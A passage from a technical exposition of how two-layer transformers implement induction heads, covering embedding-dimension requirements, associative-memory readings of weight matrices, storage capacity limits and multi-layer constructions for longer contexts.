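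The most-recent version also requires a "no match" symbol for tokens that have not appeared before. The start token can provide this symbol if its value encodes "no match" and its score is the same for every query, set between the highest score a non-match can reach and the lowest a match can have. The start token then gets nearly all of the attention when there is no match and almost none when there is one. This takes one extra coordinate to mark the start token and another for the new symbol.

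### Averaging over all matches

Without the recency penalty, all matches have the same score and so the same weight. Let $N$ be the number of matches, $c_x$ the number of them followed by token $x$, and $b_x$ the number of other positions that hold $x$. The network's output for $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta} c_x + b_x}{e^{\beta} N + n - N} .$$

As $\beta$ grows, this approaches $c_x / N$, the conditional 1-gram. On ACABDACDCA, $\beta = 5$ already gives 65.7% for C and 32.7% for B. The weight on non-matches is at most $n e^{-\beta}$, so $\beta = 2 \log n$ reduces it to at most $1/n$. For a million tokens, this $\beta$ is 27.6. Rajaraman and colleagues note that a precision proportional to $\log n$ is enough for an error of this order.

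Choosing the token with the largest output also solves a third version of the task, where the goal is to predict the most frequent successor. Yang and colleagues solve that version by keeping a separate count for each of the $S^2$ possible token pairs and comparing the counts in a feed-forward layer. The averaging head needs only the $S$ counts for pairs that begin with the current token.

For a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, the best estimate also includes a small correction for pairs not yet seen. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, Edelman and colleagues derive the estimate

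$$\frac{c_x + 1}{N + S},$$

as if each possible successor had occurred once before the sequence began. (The formula ignores what the first token reveals about the chain, which matters less and less as the sequence grows.) Their construction produces $c_x/N$ without this correction, but the start token can supply it exactly. Give the start token a score of $\beta + \log S$ for every query and a value of $1/S$ for every token. Its weight is then $S$ times that of a match, and for large $\beta$ the output is

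$$\frac{e^{\beta} c_x + S e^{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{S}}{e^{\beta} N + S e^{\beta}} = \frac{c_x + 1}{N + S} .$$

For the sequence ABACA, this gives probability 1/5 to A and 2/5 each to B and C. If the current token is new, the network assigns all tokens equal probability instead of using their frequencies so far.

The outputs here are probabilities, but a standard language model would apply a softmax to them, turning the 0.01, 0.49 and 0.49 in the last row of the table into 24%, 38% and 38%. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by replacing the final softmax with $\max(0, z)$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model that keeps the softmax must output the logarithms of the probabilities, which a feed-forward layer can approximate. Multiplying the outputs by a large number before the softmax would put nearly all the probability on the most frequent successor.

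### What the slots cost

Edelman and colleagues use three slots, so their embedding dimension is $3S$. Rajaraman and colleagues use $3S + 2$, with two extra coordinates for the position signal. Their position vectors enter through the keys, so the key needs a coordinate that is nonzero only at the previous position. Edelman and colleagues don't need this coordinate because they add a vector of ones to the query for the previous position. That vector has the same dot product with every one-hot vector, so the score does not depend on the token at that position.

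For tokens with $d$ coordinates, Wang and colleagues need a stream of width only $2d$, because they remove the residual connection around the second layer. The copied token then replaces the contents of the stream and needs no slot of its own. An ordinary network with a residual connection can come close to this by multiplying the copied token by 1,000 and adding it to the current one, so the leftover current token changes the output by only 0.1%. A third slot makes the construction cleaner but isn't essential.

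All of these widths grow with the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, $3S+2$ is 150,002, several times the width of even the largest residual streams in use. Vectors that are nearly orthogonal take much less room. Yang and colleagues give a recipe: choose every coordinate at random from $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, with

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\epsilon^2} \log(2S) \right\rceil .$$

With probability at least $1 - S^{-k}$, the dot product of any two different vectors is then at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value. For 50,000 tokens, $\epsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$, a slot has 2,211 coordinates and three slots have 6,633. Matches score at least 1/2 higher than non-matches, so doubling $\beta$ more than compensates for the smaller gap.

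### Getting by with a constant dimension

The width does not have to grow if the network has enough precision. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a theorem about chains of lookups that includes plain induction as the simplest case. Two layers with one head each and a constant embedding dimension are enough, with a precision proportional to $\log n$. Their model again allows arbitrary functions for the queries, keys and values, but ordinary matrices also work, with nine coordinates.

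Six of the nine coordinates form three two-coordinate slots, which store tokens as evenly spaced points on a circle. For large $S$, a match scores about $2\pi^2/S^2$ more than the closest non-match, and a larger $\beta$ makes up for this small gap.

The other three coordinates hold the numbers $1$, $i$ and $i^2$ at position $i$. They let the first layer find the previous token by a method that Yang and colleagues describe. The score for position $j$ is a multiple of

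$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \bigl(j-(i-1)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is largest at $j = i-1$ and at least one unit lower everywhere else. Since the score falls off with the square of the distance, the leakage stays bounded at any length, and the current position doesn't win even though the head may attend to it. The second layer can use the coordinate $i$ to favor recent matches.

The construction needs large numbers. To choose the most recent match, $\beta$ must grow roughly like $n S^2 \log S$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a million positions, $\beta$ is around $10^{15}$, which takes about 50 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold accurately. But the number of bits is still proportional to $\log n$, as long as the vocabulary has no more than $n$ tokens.

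Points on a circle can represent a single token but not a distribution over tokens. With four tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), an even mixture of the first and third averages to (0, 0), as does an even mixture of the second and fourth, so the network cannot tell the two mixtures apart from the head's output. The constant-dimension result holds for the most-recent version and for inputs with one match, while the constructions that output the full conditional 1-gram use a dimension that grows with $S$.

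### Two layers against one

Even one-hot slots are narrow for the three symbols in the INDEX proof. The table compares the embedding dimensions that the results require when each layer has one head. The last column is for three symbols and a million tokens, and its two lower bounds assume 32-bit numbers.

| Result | Version of the task | Requirement | Dimension in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, lower bound by Sanford and colleagues | Most recent or averaging | $hmp$ at least proportional to $n$ | At least about 3,900 |
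| One layer, lower bound by the method of Rajaraman and colleagues | Averaging, error at most $1/(3n)$ | $2ph + mp + 2 \ge n/2$ | At least about 15,600 |
| Two layers, Edelman and colleagues | Averaging | $m = 3S$ | 9 |
| Two layers, Rajaraman and colleagues | Averaging | $m = 3S + 2$ | 11 |
| Two layers, Wang and colleagues | Softmax average | $m = 2S$ with one-hot tokens | 6 |
| Two layers, tokens on a circle | Most recent | $m = 9$ for any $S$ | 9 |

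The network with tokens on a circle needs about 46 bits of precision in this example, mostly to store the squares of the positions. Its size $hmp$, counting both heads, is about 830. If Alice rounds her numbers as Sanford and colleagues propose, a single layer needs a size of at least about 125,000.

The INDEX proof shows that two layers allow a smaller network only above roughly 4,400 tokens, where the lower bound for one layer exceeds the size of the two-layer network. At a thousand tokens, the two-layer network needs about 26 bits and has a size of about 470, while the lower bound is only about 125, so the proof does not rule out a one-layer network of the same size.

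## Reading the weight matrices as stores of token pairs

In the slot construction, every weight matrix is a sum of outer products of pairs of one-hot vectors. The same sums work with other vectors, so a network can contain the same circuit even if its tokens do not each have their own coordinate. Bietti and colleagues use this fact to read the weight matrices of a small transformer as associative memories.

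### Storing and recalling pairs

An associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of an input $u_i$ and an output $v_i$:

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i u_i^{\top} .$$

$\alpha_i$ is the strength of pair $i$. If the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles, then $W u_i = \alpha_i v_i$, because every other term contains a dot product $u_k \cdot u_i = 0$. A transformer usually needs only a score, $v_j^{\top} W u_i$, which measures how well output $j$ goes with input $i$. Attention scores and next-token scores both have this form.

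Take $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $v_1 = (1, 0)$, and $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ with $v_2 = (0, 1)$. With strengths of 1, the matrix is

$$W = v_1 u_1^{\top} + v_2 u_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W u_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 + 0.64 \\ 0.48 - 0.48 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = v_1 .$$

At most two nonzero vectors can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so a third pair must overlap with the others. Adding $u_3 = (1, 0)$ with $v_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$ sets the first column of the matrix to zero. The matrix returns $(0, 0)$ for $u_3$ because the first two pairs contribute $(0.6, 0.8)$, which cancels $v_3$. It still recalls $v_1$ for $u_1$, but with a score of 0.64 instead of 1.

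### Interference between random vectors

Such overlaps are typically small if the vectors are random and have many coordinates. Suppose every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each vector then has length about 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ terms with variance $1/d^2$ each, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

For a memory of $M$ pairs with strength 1, the score of a wrong output $j$ for input $i$ is

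$$v_j^{\top} W u_i = (v_j \cdot v_i)(u_i \cdot u_i) + (v_j \cdot v_j)(u_j \cdot u_i) + \sum_{k \ne i, j} (v_j \cdot v_k)(u_k \cdot u_i) .$$

The terms for pairs $i$ and $j$ each have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, because one factor is about 1. Every other term is a product of two small numbers and has a typical size of $1/d$. About $M$ of these terms with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{M}/d$. The interference is therefore of order

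$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\sqrt{M}}{d},$$

while the right output scores about 1.

Bietti and colleagues used networks with $d = 128$, so $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.09. For that width, the table gives the standard deviation of the wrong scores, counting both $1/\sqrt{d}$ terms, and the typical highest wrong score if the wrong scores behave like independent Gaussian variables.

| Stored pairs $M$ | $\sqrt{M}/d$ | Spread of the wrong scores | Typical highest wrong score |
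|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 255 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.8 |

With 65 or 255 pairs, the right output usually wins comfortably. With 1,000 it often loses, and with 4,000 it nearly always does.

### The three matrices of the induction head

Bietti and colleagues simplified their two-layer network so that each trained matrix had a single role. They froze the token, position and output vectors at random values, along with several of the attention matrices, and merged each layer's query and key matrices into one matrix $W_K$. The attention score between two positions with vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ is then $x_q^{\top} W_K x_k$.

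Let $w_E(k)$ be the input vector of token $k$, $w_U(k)$ its output vector and $p_t$ the vector of position $t$. The network can do induction with these three matrices:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, \bigl(\Phi_1 w_E(k)\bigr)^{\top}, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\, \bigl(W_V^2 w_E(k)\bigr)^{\top} .$$

Here $T$ is the sequence length, $N$ the number of tokens and $Q$ the set of tokens that can be triggers. The first-layer head copies what it attends to through the frozen matrix $\Phi_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1$.

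| Matrix | What each stored pair links | Pairs for 256 positions and 65 characters |
|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | A position and the position before it | 255 |
| $W_K^2$ | A trigger token and its own copied version | 65 with random triggers, 3 with fixed ones |
| $W_O^2$ | An attended token, as the second head passes it on, and the output vector of that token | 65 |

Suppose a sequence contains "ab" and ends in "a". At the b, $W_K^1$ matches the position vector with that of the previous position, so the first head adds $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ to the residual stream. At the final a, $W_K^2$ matches $w_E(a)$ with $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$, so the second head attends to the b. That head returns $W_V^2 w_E(b)$, which $W_O^2$ maps to the output vector of b.

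As in the slot construction, the strengths in $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ must be well above 1 to concentrate the attention. Multiplying the matrix by 20 also multiplies the interference by 20, but it widens the gap between the right score and the wrong ones. With 255 pairs, the right score becomes 20 and the highest wrong score is typically 10.

### Remapping, and ignoring the rest of a sum

The slot construction uses an identity block to move a copied token into separate coordinates. In the network of Bietti and colleagues, the random matrix $\Phi_1$ has this effect without being trained. If the entries of a matrix $R$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, then $Rx$ has about the same length as $x$. For $x$ of length 1, the dot product $x \cdot Rx$ has mean 0 and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying by $R$, which Bietti and colleagues call remapping, thus gives each token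 a second vector nearly at right angles to the original and to the vectors of all other tokens.

After the first layer, the stream at a position is a sum that includes the current token, its position vector and the remapped previous token. Matrix multiplication is linear, so $W_K^2$ acts on each part of the sum separately. It stores nothing for position vectors or unmapped tokens on the key side, so those parts contribute only interference.

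This filtering adds noise to the scores at moderate widths. In the first layer, queries and keys are sums of a token vector and a position vector, so each score is the sum of the intended position-position product and three unwanted products. With 255 pairs and $d = 128$, the spread of the wrong scores rises from 0.18 to about 0.31, and the highest of 254 wrong scores rises to about 0.86. Late in the sequence, the plain sum of outer products would often select the wrong position. Training can do better by adjusting the matrix to cancel some of the overlaps.

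### The store of ordinary bigrams

The network also has to predict the characters that follow ordinary tokens. Bietti and colleagues assign this to the feed-forward matrix, which in their simplified network is linear:

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^{\top},$$

where $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ is the probability that $j$ follows $i$ in the Shakespeare text. Apart from interference, the score of $j$ after $i$ is the logarithm of that probability, and the final softmax turns the logarithms back into the probabilities. With 65 characters, the matrix stores 4,225 pairs, far more than the table above allows, but here each input has a whole list of outputs. Because 65 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, some matrix reproduces the entire list of scores exactly, although it is not the plain sum.

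The residual stream adds these scores to those of the induction head. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* gives the total for token $v$ after the current token $q$ when the attention is sharp:

$$\log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau\, \hat{P}(v),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the conditional 1-gram and $\tau$ the strength of the induction head's output. (The formula omits the false pair that the first position creates.) The logarithms are never positive, so ordinary knowledge can only lower a token's score. If the retrieved token has an ordinary probability of 0.001 and the best alternative has 0.3, the strength $\tau$ must exceed 5.7 for the retrieved token to win.

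With fixed triggers, the network can omit the triggers from $W_F$ and all other tokens from $W_K^2$, so that the prediction after each token uses only one source. With random triggers, any character may be a trigger. A $\tau$ large enough for triggers then also lets chance repetitions override good bigram statistics after ordinary characters, so no fixed $\tau$ is right for both.

### How gradient descent writes the pairs

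Bietti and colleagues also explain why training would produce sums of this kind. Language models usually learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Suppose a single matrix $W$ predicts a token $y$ from a token $z$, with $w_U(k)^{\top} W w_E(z)$ as the score of token $k$. Let $\hat{p}(k \mid z)$ be the probability that the model gives to $k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of $k$ is $\hat{p}(k \mid z) - 1$ if $k$ is the correct token and $\hat{p}(k \mid z)$ otherwise. The derivative of that score with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^{\top}$. Averaging over the data gives

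$$\nabla L(W) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z \Bigl[ \bigl( \hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z) \bigr)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^{\top} \Bigr],$$

where $p(k \mid z)$ is the true probability. Every step adds multiples of outer products between output and input vectors, so $W$ remains an associative memory throughout training, plus a remnant of its random starting values.

If $W$ starts at zero and there are 65 tokens, the model initially gives every token probability 1/65. One example in which b follows a adds $64/65$ of the step size to the pair (a, b) and subtracts $1/65$ of it from every other pair that starts with a. When the model already gives b a probability of 90%, the same example adds only a tenth of the step size to (a, b).

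Inputs inside a transformer are sums, so Bietti and colleagues generalize the result to an arbitrary input vector $x$. The direction of each step then depends on averages of $x$:

$$-\nabla L(W) = \sum_{k} p_k\, w_U(k)\, (\mu_k - \hat{\mu}_k)^{\top},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in which $k$ is the correct token, $\mu_k$ is the average input in those examples, and $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the average input weighted by how strongly the model predicts $k$. Whatever is the same in both averages cancels.

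Their example is a network that must output a token $y$ from $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where the position $t$ is random and irrelevant. When the correct token is $k$, the average input is $w_E(k)$ plus the average of all position vectors. The average over all data contains the same position term, so it drops out. After one step of size $\eta$ from $W = 0$,

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k} w_U(k)\, \bigl( w_E(k) - \bar{w}_E \bigr)^{\top},$$

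where $\bar{w}_E$ is the average token vector. If the vectors are at right angles, the correct token scores $\eta/N$ more than any other, at every position. With 65 tokens and a step size of 1,000, the difference is 15.4, enough for near-certainty after one step.

The cancellation requires a lot of data. If each token appeared only ten times, the matrix would also link it to the ten positions where it appeared, and each of those links would be a tenth as strong as the link to the token itself.

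Bietti and colleagues extend the argument to the whole induction head, with one gradient step on each of the three matrices in turn:

1. For $W_O^2$, attention is still uniform, so its input is an average over the whole sequence. The correct next token is certain to be in that average, while other tokens appear only by chance. The step therefore pairs each token's value vector with its output vector.
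2. For $W_K^2$, the gradient favors positions that hold the correct next token. What the first layer has written there is an average over earlier tokens, which includes the trigger. The step pairs the trigger with its remapped copy.
3. For $W_K^1$, the gradient favors whatever position brings that copy to the place where the second layer needs it, which is the position just before. The step pairs $p_t$ with $p_{t-1}$.

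The proof assumes one trigger per sequence, equally likely tokens and a loss only at the trigger's second appearance. In the step for $W_K^2$, the useful signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the errors is of order $T/N$, so the vocabulary size $N$ has to be much larger than the square of the sequence length $T$. Bietti and colleagues used 65 characters and 256 positions in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover them. They describe their bound on the errors as crude, and a finer one might relax the condition on vocabulary size.

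### How many pairs fit

The interference derivation also shows when a memory is full. The highest of $n$ Gaussian numbers with spread $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. With $n$ stored pairs the spread is about $\sqrt{n}/d$, so the highest wrong score reaches the right one when $d^2 = 2n \log n$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the exact limit for large random memories. A matrix that ranks every right output first almost certainly exists if $d^2$ exceeds $2n \log n$ by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly does not if $d^2$ falls short by any fixed percentage.

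The impossibility proof resembles the arguments against one attention head with a linear readout. Each requirement is that the right score minus the wrong score be positive. Barnfield and colleagues show that some combination of these differences, with positive coefficients, is always zero, so no matrix can meet all the requirements.

The plain sum of outer products needs about $8n\log n$, four times as much. Its right scores also fluctuate, and about $n^2$ comparisons must all come out correctly. Most pairs are already safely right just above $2n\log n$, so Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small share of the coordinates to strengthen only the pairs that the plain sum gets wrong or nearly wrong. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found a related pattern in trained matrices. Training brings nearly all the right scores to just above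 the highest wrong score instead of letting them scatter widely.

At $d = 128$, the formulas give about 350 pairs for the plain sum and 1,160 for the best matrix. These figures are rough because the formulas hold in the limit of large $d$. Giorlandino and colleagues observed that trained matrices of moderate size store more pairs than the limit predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the 1,160 to about 1,800. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the best matrix needs a width of about 1,040 and the plain sum about 2,080, compared with 150,002 for the one-hot slots.

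Naming one of $n$ outputs takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so at full capacity the best matrix stores about 0.72 bits per weight, whatever its size. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) had already proved that the capacity of both linear and feed-forward memories is proportional to the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) measured capacity in bits in transformers trained on random binary sequences and found that it was also roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

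The limit is much lower if the memory has to return the stored vector itself. The unwanted part of $W u_i$ is a sum of about $n$ vectors of length $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its length is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. This is as large as the stored vector once $n$ reaches $d$. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts the limit for reliable linear recall at about one pair per key dimension. Ranking allows more pairs because it tests the result only along the directions of the possible outputs.

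A weight matrix also stores fewer associations when many inputs share a few outputs. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2024) analyze this case in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*. All the inputs with the same wrong output add to that output's score, and each contributes about $1/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $1/d$, so a $d \times d$ matrix stores only about $d/\log d$ associations.

With so little capacity, it matters which pairs the memory keeps. Cabannes and colleagues assume that the input of rank $x$ has frequency proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, as words in a language roughly do. With $\alpha = 2$, the 100 most frequent inputs make up 99.4% of occurrences. They compare two ways of setting the strengths.

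| Strengths | Error due to limited width | Effect of doubling $d$ when $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the $d$ or so most frequent inputs, zero for the rest | $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$ | Error halves |
| Proportional to frequency | $d^{-(\alpha-1)/2\alpha}$ | Error falls by 16% |

Limited data add an error of order $T^{-1+1/\alpha}$, where $T$ is now the number of examples, because some inputs never appear in the training data. Storing all pairs with equal strength is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Strengths proportional to frequency do worse because interference from the most frequent pairs overwhelms the rare ones. One gradient step on a large batch produces exactly these proportional strengths. Many steps on small batches with a large step size come closer to equal strengths, but each step can also overwrite older pairs.

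Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, found the same effect when every input has its own output. After one step of gradient descent, pair $i$ has a strength of about $i^{-\alpha}$, while the output of the most frequent pair gets a stray score of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any input. Only about the first $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ pairs exceed that score. The optimizer Muon, which evens out the main directions of the gradient before each step, stores about $d^{1 + 1/(2\alpha)}$ pairs in one step. For $d = 128$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, these formulas give 5 pairs for gradient descent and 645 for Muon, without logarithmic factors. With more steps, both methods approach a capacity of about $d^2$, again up to logarithmic factors.

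All these limits assume fixed random vectors. Cabannes and colleagues point out that a network free to choose its vectors could give every input the vector of its output and use the identity matrix as its memory. In their experiments, two dimensions were enough for 100 inputs and 5 outputs. The embedding table then holds the associations, which helps little when many heads share the table and need different associations.

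### Combinations of inputs

A linear memory maps the sum of two inputs to the sum of their outputs, $W(u_i + u_j) = Wu_i + Wu_j$, so it cannot give the combination an unrelated output. Adding scores is sometimes enough. If "France" adds one point each to Paris and the euro, and "capital" adds one point each to Paris and Tokyo, then Paris scores highest. Addition fails when the effect of one input depends on the other. For example, no additive scores can produce the pattern described earlier, with X after the pairs AC and BD but Y after AD and BC.

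A feed-forward layer with a nonlinearity can respond to a combination of two vectors. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\ u_i \cdot x + u_j \cdot x - 1)$ returns about 1 when $x$ contains both $u_i$ and $u_j$ and about 0 when it contains only one, and its output weights can then write any vector. The threshold also removes much of the interference. This method needs a hidden unit for every combination. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a layer of this type for facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer, in which any two parts retrieve the third. It uses three hidden units for every pair of subject and answer, or three million for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

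### Absolute and relative positions

Training has to store a separate pair in $W_K^1$ for every position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* points out that, in the analysis of Bietti and colleagues, the strength of the pair for position $t$ after one gradient step is proportional to $1/t$ times the probability that the trigger first appears just before $t$. The pair for position 200 is therefore at most one-twentieth as strong as the pair for position 10, unless triggers tend to appear late. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on 256 positions failed to store most of the pairs after position 128. Training stores no pairs for positions beyond the training length.

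The paper's alternative encodes how far back a position is. The key of the previous position contains a vector $r_{-1}$, wherever in the sequence it stands, and the first-layer matrix becomes

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^{\top} .$$

Every token is now paired with the same vector, and every position in the training data strengthens the same pairs. After one gradient step, the strength of these pairs does not depend on $t$, so the previous-token head works equally well at early and late positions.

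In this version the query contains only the current token, so if a token never appeared in training, the matrix has no pair for it and the head can't find the previous position. A head using absolute positions still could. Relative positions can also avoid this problem with a different query. If every query also contained a fixed vector $c$, the single pair $c\, r_{-1}^{\top}$ would work for all tokens and positions.

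### Heads that compress what they copy

The matrices above are $d \times d$, but a head in a standard transformer works in a smaller dimension $d'$. Its key-query and output matrices are each the product of a tall matrix and a wide one, so their rank is at most $d'$. Bietti and colleagues show that such a product can still store pairs after one update to each factor, but with overlaps of order $1/\sqrt{d'}$.

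Giorlandino and colleagues calculated how much capacity a matrix loses when its rank is limited and the vectors are random. A matrix of half the full rank stores about nine tenths as much as a full-rank matrix, and one of a quarter of the rank stores a little over 60%. They prove that matrices of limited rank can reach these capacities, but they prove that such matrices cannot exceed them only for a variant of the problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. By their formula, a head with 64 dimensions in a stream of 768, which has a twelfth of the full rank, stores about 8,700 arbitrary pairs, compared with 28,700 for a full-rank matrix. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) found that memorization in trained models grew linearly with the number of heads and quadratically with the head dimension.

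A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is well beyond 8,700, but an induction head does not have to store arbitrary pairs. If each token's output vector equals its input vector, the head only has to project the attended token onto its 64 dimensions and write the result back. For random vectors, the right token then scores 1 on a suitable scale, and the highest of the 49,999 wrong tokens scores about 0.53, compared with about 0.15 without the projection. The head can thus copy nearly every token correctly, but with a much smaller margin, and real embeddings reduce the margin further for tokens with similar vectors. Two heads that project onto different sets of 64 dimensions lower the highest wrong score to about 0.38.

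## Extending the construction to match longer contexts

An induction head that matches only a single token misses useful evidence when the tokens before it also repeat. In ACABDACDCA, the earlier As were followed by C, B and C, so averaging over them gives C two thirds of the probability. A head that matched the last two tokens, CA, would instead predict B, which followed the only earlier CA.

The two-layer circuit that matches one token can match longer contexts if each position receives more of the context. The known constructions need more heads, more layers or more precision to do this.

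### The conditional k-gram and its induction head

For any $k$, Rajaraman and colleagues define the conditional $k$-gram with the same counts as for $k = 1$, but over the last $k$ tokens:

$$\hat{P}_k(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } (x_{i-k}, \dots, x_{i-1}) = (x_{n-k+1}, \dots, x_n) \text{ and } x_i = x}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } (x_{i-k}, \dots, x_{i-1}) = (x_{n-k+1}, \dots, x_n)}, \qquad k+1 \le i \le n .$$

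The formula is undefined if the last $k$ tokens have not appeared together before. With the same small correction as for $k=1$, it is the best possible estimate for a Markov chain of order $k$, in which the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens.

Longer contexts are more specific but recur less often. Two symbols can form 256 contexts of length eight, so each appears only about four times in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so longer contexts help mainly where text repeats.

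Rajaraman and colleagues call a head a $k$th-order induction head if its attention from the last position to position $i$ is greatest exactly when the $k$ tokens before $i$ equal the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. When the scores are large, the head outputs the conditional $k$-gram, as in the single-token case.

The query at the last position must therefore encode $x_{n-k+1}, \dots, x_n$, and the key at position $i$ must encode $x_{i-k}, \dots, x_{i-1}$. The query's window includes the token at its own position, while the key's window ends one token earlier. Any position can act as a query or a key, so the stream at each position must contain both windows.

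### One head for each token of context

The direct extension has $k$ heads in the first layer, and head $j$ copies the token from $j$ places earlier into its own slot. On ACABDACDCA with $k = 2$, position 10 then holds its own A, the C from position 9 and the D from position 8. The second-layer score is $\beta$ times the number of matching tokens. Position 4, which comes after CA, scores $2\beta$, and every other position scores $\beta$ or 0.

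A full match always beats the best partial match by $\beta$, whatever $k$ is, so the margin of 18.4 that was enough for one token in a million is still enough, and the precision does not have to grow with $k$. The embedding dimension does grow. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that two attention-only layers can compute the conditional $k$-gram this way with an embedding dimension of $(k+2)S + k + 1$, where $S$ is the vocabulary size. The stream has $k+1$ token slots, an output slot, and $k+1$ coordinates for the position signal. The first few positions lack some of their predecessors, so the sequence needs $k$ start tokens instead of one.

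The same design works when each token depends on $k$ earlier positions that are not the last $k$. Nichani, Damian and Lee studied this case in 2024, in a paper on how transformers learn causal structure. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, their two-layer model with $k$ heads has

$$\bigl(k + (k+1)^2\bigr)(S+T)^2 + T(S+T)$$

parameters for sequences of length $T$. With 10 symbols, 1,000 positions and $k = 4$, that is 30.6 million. Most of this comes from giving every position its own coordinate, so the count says little about the cost of the extra heads.

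Wang and colleagues obtain a similar result for their softmax average. The scores in their first layer fall steadily with distance, so one head can single out the previous token but not the one before it. Isolating that earlier token requires combining several heads. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to the previous token, 0.99% to the second token back and about 0.01% to the rest. Subtracting 0.99 times the output of a much sharper head leaves 0.0099 times the second token back, and multiplying by 101 restores it with an error of about 1%.

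Their theorem shows that with $H$ heads, the error is at most $(C/H)^q$ at any sequence length. The exponent $q$ can be any positive whole number, and $C$ grows in proportion to $q^2$ and to the context length. A number of heads proportional to the context length is therefore enough to keep the error below any fixed level.

### Doubling the window with each layer

Extra layers can replace the extra heads. Rajaraman and colleagues give an attention-only construction with one head per layer, in which each layer doubles the number of tokens that a position holds:

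1. The first layer brings in the token one place back, so every position holds two tokens.
2. The second layer brings in everything held two places back. Position 10 of ACABDACDCA had A and C, position 8 had D and C, and position 10 now has all four.
3. The third layer reaches four places back and extends the window to eight tokens.

In each layer, the head splits its attention equally between the current position and the more distant one. The final layer's matrices separate the two parts by subtraction and then compare contexts as in the construction with $k$ heads.

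Rajaraman and colleagues put the total at $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, which is one too few. For $k = 1$ the formula gives one layer, but the paper uses two to build the conditional 1-gram, and one head with a linear readout cannot do induction even on five tokens. For $k = 6$ the formula gives three layers, which the paper's own lower bound rules out.

The slip is in the last step of the proof. A position needs its own token and the $k$ before it, which takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ gathering layers. The proof lets the final layer read this full window when only $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil - 1$ layers have come before it. Counting the matching layer separately gives a total of

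$$\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1 .$$

| Context length $k$ | Layers in the published formula | Gathering layers | Gathering and matching layers | Fewest layers that the paper's lower bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no bound |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | no bound |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Even with the correction, the depth grows only with the logarithm of $k$. The construction saves heads but not width, because the stream still needs a slot for every token in the window. Its dimension can be as large as $2k(S+1)+S$.

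### The limit for attention alone

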